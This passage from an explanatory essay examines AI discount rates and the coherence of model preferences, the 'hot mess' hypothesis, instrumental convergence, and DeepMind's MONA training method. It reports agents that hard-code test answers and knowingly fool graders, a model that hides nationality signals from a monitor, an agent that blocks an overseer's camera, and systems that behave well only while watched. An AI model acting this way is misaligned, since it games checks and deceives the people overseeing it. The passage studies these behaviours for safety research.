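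*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the basic test on seven newer models, including Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. A single ranking for each subject, such as animals or countries, predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average. But the study also reports a gap between these rankings and the models' behaviour, so a consistent ranking in a survey may not guide what a model does.

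The forced-choice format may create some of the consistency in a model's preferences. A model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't reply that it has no preference, and may produce a ranking that it wouldn't use anywhere else.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) challenges the idea of a single scale. It argues that the remaining inconsistencies, which Mazeika and colleagues' method treats as noise, form patterns. If a model picks x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time, it should pick x over z at least 80% of the time. The model gpt-oss-20b broke this rule in moral dilemmas. The researchers also checked for violations while keeping the prompt and option order fixed.

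That rule follows from a single scale only if every outcome is equally noisy, and Mazeika and colleagues let the noise vary between outcomes. Suppose x, y and z have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with variances of 4, 0.25 and 0.25. Their formula predicts that the AI picks x over y 69% of the time, y over z 92% of the time and x over z only 83% of the time. Violations of the rule therefore don't refute their model. The better evidence against it is that several rankings predicted choices more accurately than a single ranking did.

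In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to judge people's preferences in flights, apartments and hotels, and found large inconsistencies. No single utility function could reproduce the answers. The models were judging other people's preferences, so these results don't directly contradict those for the models' own preferences, but they matter for an agent that shops on a user's behalf.

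*Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses a stricter test. It creates seven versions of each outcome, in which one property gets steadily stronger, and checks whether a model's preferences change accordingly. A test of patience, for example, could keep a payment at $110 and lengthen the delay with each version.

A system could score perfectly on all of these tests and still have present bias, because the tests examine preferences at one moment. In week 0, the chooser in the money pump ranks $100 today first, $110 in week 53 second and $100 in week 52 third. This ranking has no cycle, and her inconsistency appears only when week 52 arrives. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had fewer cycles, but also that their choices about money fitted a hyperbola better.

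### The hot mess hypothesis

The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) has proposed a "hot mess" theory, which holds that behaviour becomes less coherent as intelligence increases. To test it, he had colleagues list 60 AI models, organisms, well-known people and organisations. Five people ranked the list by intelligence and six by coherence, which included how well a single fixed goal could explain each one's behaviour. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models, those ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

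Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study, and the raters often disagreed about coherence. He also suggested that they might understand fewer of a clever animal's actions, which would make a crow seem less coherent than a sea anemone even if it isn't. An agent can also become more effective while becoming less coherent. If its ability rises from 10 to 100 while the share it uses coherently falls from 80% to 30%, the ability it can apply to a goal rises from 8 to 30.

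Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested a narrower version of the hypothesis by giving models the same task many times. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias here is a statistical term for the distance between the average answer and the right one, so it includes any systematic error, not just decision biases. Variance is how widely the answers scatter around their average. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence".

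Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that answers 108 half the time and 112 the other half has a squared bias of 100 and a variance of 4, so its error-incoherence is about 4%. A model that alternates between 88 and 112 is right on average, so it has a bias of 0, a variance of 144 and an error-incoherence of 100%.

The researchers used versions of this formula suited to multiple-choice questions and software tests. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The models' errors became more erratic as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. The same was true when the researchers compared the longer half of the attempts at a single question with the shorter half.

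Model size had a mixed effect on the consistency of errors. On general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were more systematic on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser moving step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their systematic error fell faster than their random error, so they seemed to learn the right goal before they learned to pursue it consistently.

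Averaging several answers reduces the scatter but not the systematic error. If the squared bias is 100 and the variance is 144, variance makes up 59% of the error. Averaging 16 independent answers cuts the variance to 9 and its share to about 8%. If a company used this method to make an AI more reliable, the AI would still have any present bias that all the answers shared. An agent that acts in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo the first one.

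*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), by the LessWrong user RobertM, objects that the results on model size, if anything, point the other way. In Google's Gemma 3 family, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions. RobertM also notes that the measure ignores how large the error is, so a system that nearly always succeeds would score as highly incoherent if its few errors were random. A commenter added that good players of some games deliberately choose at random.

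One of the paper's researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that the study covered only one aspect of coherence. In a separate reply, Sohl-Dickstein defended the measure, arguing that it describes what failures look like when they happen and that a wrong goal is less dangerous if it changes from one run to the next. He made an exception for wrong goals that training directly rewards.

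*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the questions, rather than the model, may explain why answers vary more after longer reasoning. A short argument may make only one or two answers to a question seem plausible, while a longer one can make a case for several, so answers would vary more whichever model gave them. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the original paper's measure combines errors that have different causes and would need different remedies.

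The correlation between longer reasoning and erratic errors is well supported in these 2025 models, but its cause is uncertain. The experiments also can't show whether present bias grows or shrinks, because they need a right answer and there is no agreed right discount rate. An agent that abandoned its plan and took the $100 in every run would show no variance, despite its present bias.

### A flaw in the means or part of the goal

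The arguments for self-repair apply to some biases much more than others. A bias in means, such as anchoring on a random number or failing to look two moves ahead, makes an agent worse at getting what it wants. An agent that discovers such a bias has a reason to remove it, whatever its goal is. Training that rewards results will also tend to remove the bias if it lowers the score.

A bias in ends is part of what the agent wants. Someone with an exponential discount rate of 30% a year may seem far too impatient, but her plans are consistent and the trader's swaps can't exploit her. Greater intelligence would make her better at getting early rewards. Bostrom argues that agents generally achieve their current goals better if they keep them, which would give her a reason to stay impatient. *Utility Engineering* gives a hint of this in language models. The larger the model, the more strongly its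 answers disfavoured futures in which its strongest preferences were reversed.

Competition can still favour patient agents even if no agent changes its goals. A fund that reinvests a 5% return every year grows more than 11-fold in 50 years, while one that spends the return stays the same size, so patient funds would end up with most of the money. Training can also favour impatience, as it did for the shopping assistant that learned from immediate ratings.

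Present bias falls between the two. In week 0, swapping back in week 52 looks to the chooser like a mistake that will cost her money, so she has a reason to remove the bias. When week 52 comes, she wants to swap back and has no reason to regret giving in to the bias.

### What each position predicts

The orthogonality thesis allows almost any goal, so it alone predicts nothing about β or δ. The other positions make different predictions about present bias as systems become much more capable.

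| Position | Prediction for present bias |
|---|---|
| Exploitable agents repair themselves | β moves towards 1, while δ could take any value |
| Exploitation exerts only a limited push (Bales) | β moves towards 1 mainly where reversals are common and costly |
| Rationality is a design choice | β depends on design and training more than on capability |
| Preferences become coherent with scale (*Utility Engineering*) | Choices made on any one date fit together, but β may stay below 1 |
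| Hot mess | Reversals vary from run to run, especially in long tasks |

Existing results don't distinguish between these. The β values close to 1 that fit the EconEvals rates are compatible with every row, and the Malberg benchmark showed no consistent effect of model size on hyperbolic discounting. Neither EconEvals nor the Malberg benchmark required a model to keep to a plan as time passed.

An experiment could distinguish between these positions by running the money pump many times on each of several agents of different sizes. If an agent nearly always paid for both swaps, it would have a present bias that it did not foresee. If it refused the first swap but paid for a version that it could not undo, it would have foreseen the bias without removing it. An agent with no present bias (β = 1) would pay for the first swap and then keep the $110. The hot mess hypothesis predicts that the same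 agent would show a mixture of these patterns, with more variation when it does a lot of other work between the two offers.

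## How an AI's time horizon affects the danger it poses

An AI can be perfectly consistent and still give weight only to outcomes within the next hour. The older worry about superintelligence usually assumes that the system is also patient, because the dangerous behaviour would require giving something up now for a later gain.

### Why the worry assumes patience

The worry rests on what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so capable agents with very different goals would tend to share them. An agent that is still running next year can do more for its goal, which gives it a reason to stop people switching it off. More money, computers and materials also help, whether the goal is to cure a disease or to count grains of sand. Even an agent with a modest goal can have a use for more resources. Bostrom imagines one that wants exactly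 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32, as long as checking didn't interfere with anything else it cared about.

All this applies to goals that extend some way into the future. Gathering resources takes time and effort before it helps, and Bostrom accepts that a very high discount rate would strongly discourage such investment. Suppose an agent can have 10 units of whatever it wants now, or spend two years building up influence that will bring it 1,000 units in 24 months. The later reward is worth this much to three different agents today:

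- Exponential, with a discount factor of 0.8 a month: 1,000 × 0.8^24 = 4.7, so it takes the 10
- Exponential, with a discount factor of 0.99 a month: 1,000 × 0.99^24 = 786, so it waits
- Hyperbolic, with k = 1 a month: 1,000 / (1 + 24) = 40, so it waits

Over a single month the hyperbolic agent is the least patient of the three, since it values a reward due in a month at only half its amount. It still waits two years for the 1,000 because its discount curve flattens at longer delays, so human-like discounting does not by itself remove long-term plans. An exponential agent also waits if its monthly discount factor is above about 0.825, which means an annual discount rate below about 900%. Even at GPT-4's 2023 rate of 119%, which is high compared with human figures, the 1,000 would be worth more than 200 today.

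Hyperbolic discounting does make the agent less likely to finish its plan. Suppose that in month 23 it can settle for 600 at once instead of waiting a month for the full 1,000. At the start it would have rejected this, because 600 in 23 months was worth 25 and 1,000 a month later was worth 40. By month 23 the 1,000 is worth only 500, so it takes the 600. It has still spent almost two years gathering influence, and using that influence a month early doesn't make the agent any safer for people in its way.

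A steep exponential rate is not complete protection either, because an impatient agent can still accumulate a great deal if every step brings a quick return. The agent with a discount factor of 0.8 refuses the two-year project, but it would accept an investment that turns 10 into 13 within a month, because 13 × 0.8 = 10.4. If it can reinvest on the same terms every month, it will, and after 24 months it will have about 5,400. Bostrom makes a related point about expansion through space. The benefits of a probe launched in the distant future count for almost nothing today, but so do its costs, so discounting need never make the agent stop expanding.

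### Could short-term systems do most of the work?

If long-term goals are part of what makes an AI dangerous, developers could try to build systems without them. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, accept that AI will surpass people in many fields and that someone may build a powerful system with long-term goals. But they doubt that there are several key domains in which only such systems will be powerful. If systems with short-term goals are about as useful, a hostile AI with long-term goals would have to defeat people who also have capable AI.

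They define a short-term goal as one whose result people can judge on its own merits, such as designing a bridge or writing software. Maximising a company's value over a decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until it has been carried out. They imagine a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a company run entirely by AI, and doubt that the all-AI company would have much of an advantage.

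Their main reason is that the world becomes unpredictable at long range, so extra skill at processing information helps less and less. Complex weather models beat simple rules at forecasting a few days ahead but lose their advantage further out. They also cite Swedish army tests in which the heads of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2. This is weak evidence because, as a commenter on the essay pointed out, experience also matters greatly in running a company, and such tests capture only some kinds of ability.

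The simulated startup in CEO-Bench gives them mixed support. A simple program tuned for the simulation beat every AI agent. But most of the models never made a profit, so skill still mattered a good deal over 500 days.

Barak and Edelman also expect long tasks to be hard to train on. If every step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, only about 0.5% of 50-step attempts reach the reward, so the system has little to learn from. Developers would then train on short tasks, and a system trained that way would have no obvious reason to give up reward on one task to earn more on a later one. Their example is an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its own later work. It could write a faulty test, accept a low score for it, and pass easily from then on. They argue that it would not learn to do this if training rewarded each task separately.

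### How correcting a system can lengthen its horizon

The same commenter agreed that AI's advantage probably lies in short, well-defined tasks, but described how training on quick feedback could still go wrong. Suppose a company trains an AI to write code. Managers could review the code and ask the AI to explain its decisions, or they could run the code and see what happens in the first hour. Running it is usually more informative. But training on the first hour's results also rewards anything that makes that hour look good, including altering logs and suppressing complaints, and the AI could do these things without planning beyond the hour.

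Current systems already cheat in similar ways. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that agents often hard-code answers to the tests that check their work, or exploit the tests themselves. The agents reason explicitly about fooling the grader, and sometimes keep cheating after being told not to.

The rest of the commenter's argument is more speculative. In it, the company discovers the altered logs weeks later and trains the AI not to do it again. The AI may learn not to tamper at all, or it may learn only to avoid tampering that people would discover weeks later. In the second case, the correction would have trained it to take account of events weeks away.

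Selection alone could have the same effect. Suppose 95 of 100 candidate systems care only about the first hour, and five have more distant goals. The company rejects the 95 because they tamper whenever they can, and keeps the five because they behave well while anyone might check. The commenter's "wild" guess was a 40% chance that tampering becomes a significant problem with current methods. The commenter gave a 25% chance to a related problem, in which an AI that already has a long-term goal performs well in training so that training doesn't change the goal.

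Others in the discussion disagreed about who would be harmed by the tampering. If it harms the company, as a dishonest employee would, the company has a reason to find the cause. If it harms society instead, a quick fix that hides the symptoms is more tempting, as with the overuse of antibiotics. One commenter proposed dividing the work, so that one AI writes code, another looks for faults, and people judge each by a simple measure such as how fast a website loads. The commenter thought this promising but uncertain, because people would have to settle disputes between expert AIs whose work they could not follow.

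### Rewarding only the next step

Google DeepMind researchers have tested a way to keep an agent's horizon short on purpose. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, target multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in an undesirable way by combining steps that would not be enough on their own. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it trains the agent to choose each step to maximise

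reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the one after + …

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces this with

reward now + approval now

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later, given without seeing what follows. The developer in effect sets the agent's discount factor to zero and relies on the overseer to consider later effects. The agent can still carry out a long plan, but training encourages this only if each step looks good to the overseer.

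One experiment closely resembles Barak and Edelman's example of an AI programmer. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. The model earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, even if they didn't cover the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, ordinary reinforcement learning had taught it to write the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, its test used a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA sorted the list. It scored lower on the measured reward but better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. Both models were trained with the same reward rules, so the difference came from the horizon. This supports Barak and Edelman's prediction, but only for developers who keep the rewards separate.

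In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers rigged the data so that the right answer was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while deciding by cash flow alone was right 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With ordinary training, the model scored higher, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in the summaries. The model had learned to describe English applicants' finances in a gloomier tone. With MONA, it scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

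The third test is a miniature version of gathering influence. An agent on a small grid is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees the box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera, it can push in two boxes and score twice. Blocking the camera takes a few moves, each with a 0.01-point penalty, and raises the score only later. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from the data released with the original study. Ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. MONA also retrained an agent that had started out always blocking the camera.

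MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. The AI programmer could still write code that just lists the expected answers to its tests, one of the habits MIRI describes. MONA also does not prevent flattery within a single reply.

The overseer must also judge a step without seeing its results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval of a loan summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it, the model went back to signalling nationality through tone. This requirement conflicts with the hindsight ratings that improved Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant, because showing raters the outcome gives an agent that acts over many steps a reason to manipulate what they see. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to base approval on foresight and use other methods against single-step cheating.

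However, a MONA agent misses good plans that nobody understands. In a 2016 game against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. A MONA agent can still outperform its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the future reward an expert could expect after each step, a perfectly trained agent does at least as well as the expert. But they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they preferred better monitoring.

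Approval that good may be hard to obtain. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the camera game with one that had learned from examples to tell intended behaviour from cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and an agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat. The result does not show whether a learned overseer can be both safe and useful.

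The agent could also pick up human biases from its overseer. A manager who prefers quick patches to careful repairs would approve the patches, and MONA would train the agent to produce them. The agent's discount factor of zero does not prevent this, because its training takes future consequences into account only through the manager's approval.

### What a short horizon can cost

In his report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith argues that short-horizon systems can serve long projects if people can check the steps. For example, someone who doesn't know how to make a billion dollars legally and ethically might still recognise a good next step. An AI that cared only about immediate approval would then do best by suggesting such steps.

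People want AI to avoid distant harms that nobody mentioned in the request. Carlsmith gives the example of a user who wants help building a bomb that will not go off for a decade. Similarly, a short task should not leave drinking water poisoned a century from now. An AI that cares only about the next hour has no reason of its own to avoid such harms, so someone else has to notice the risk.

An AI that advises a government could do damage even with an ordinary discount rate. Suppose a policy will cause $1 billion of harm in 100 years. At 3.8% a year, the lowest overall rate in EconEvals, preventing that harm is worth about $24 million today. At 11.4%, the highest, it is worth about $20,000. The models applied these rates to a user's money over at most five years and may not apply them to public decisions. If a model did, it could recommend accepting enormous deferred costs even if its choices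 were consistent.

The same arithmetic can favor depleting a resource. If the timber in a forest grows in value by 3% a year, an adviser who discounts at 5% and counts only the timber will recommend cutting it all down now, because $103 next year is worth about $98 today. Unlike the overfishing of the lake, this doesn't require users to compete.

Present bias creates a different problem, repeated delay. Suppose a dam needs a $100 million repair, and each year of delay adds 4% to the bill. A hyperbolic adviser with k = 0.05 a year counts $104 million next year as $99 million now, so it recommends waiting. It would recommend paying on time for a repair due in ten years, because it counts $100 million then as $66.7 million and $104 million a year later as $67.1 million. But when the ten years are up, it recommends waiting again, and after 20 years of delay the bill is $219 million.

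Short-term results can also hide a growing risk. Heath mentions trading systems that make small, steady gains while exposing their owners to rare, catastrophic losses. Suppose such a system earns $1 million a month but has a 1% chance each month of losing $200 million. It loses about $1 million a month on average, yet it has a 79% chance of completing a two-year trial without a large loss. A developer who rewarded monthly profit would usually be training the system to keep taking that risk.

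### Comparing the two dangers

| | Patient AI with a harmful goal | Short-horizon AI that advises or governs |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers | Potentially everyone, including its developers | Mainly later users, taxpayers and future generations |
| How fast | Perhaps little harm for years, then a sudden change | Usually gradual, but sometimes a sudden crash |
| Can people notice? | Hard, because the AI has a reason to hide its plans | Easier, but short-term measures may look good |
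| Can people correct it? | Perhaps not, once it can resist | Often, though some losses are permanent |

A patient AI is more dangerous than a short-sighted one, mainly because it has a reason to resist correction. Bostrom warns that a system with long-term goals might cooperate only while cooperation served those goals, so years of good behaviour would not prove that it was safe. An AI adviser that cares only about this month's results gains nothing by protecting its position next year. Carlsmith similarly argues that if a short-horizon AI can fool its supervisors, they get plans that look good but fail, rather than plans designed to take power.

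But people may notice a delayed harm and still not act on it. Participants in the discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay pointed to climate change, where the response has been slow despite decades of measurements. People who benefit from a short-sighted policy may defend it even if the AI does not. Replacing the AI adviser also will not undo some kinds of damage, such as an exhausted aquifer or an extinct species.

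Remedies for one danger can worsen the other. Rewarding an AI adviser for results decades away would make it account for later harms, but would also give it a reason to gather influence over those decades. Separating how far ahead an AI forecasts from how far ahead its rewards extend could ease this conflict. An adviser could forecast the state of an aquifer in 2100, be rewarded now for the quality of its reasoning, and let the government decide how much weight to give conditions in 2100. Fish and colleagues found that models can already apply a stated rate to simple choices about money.
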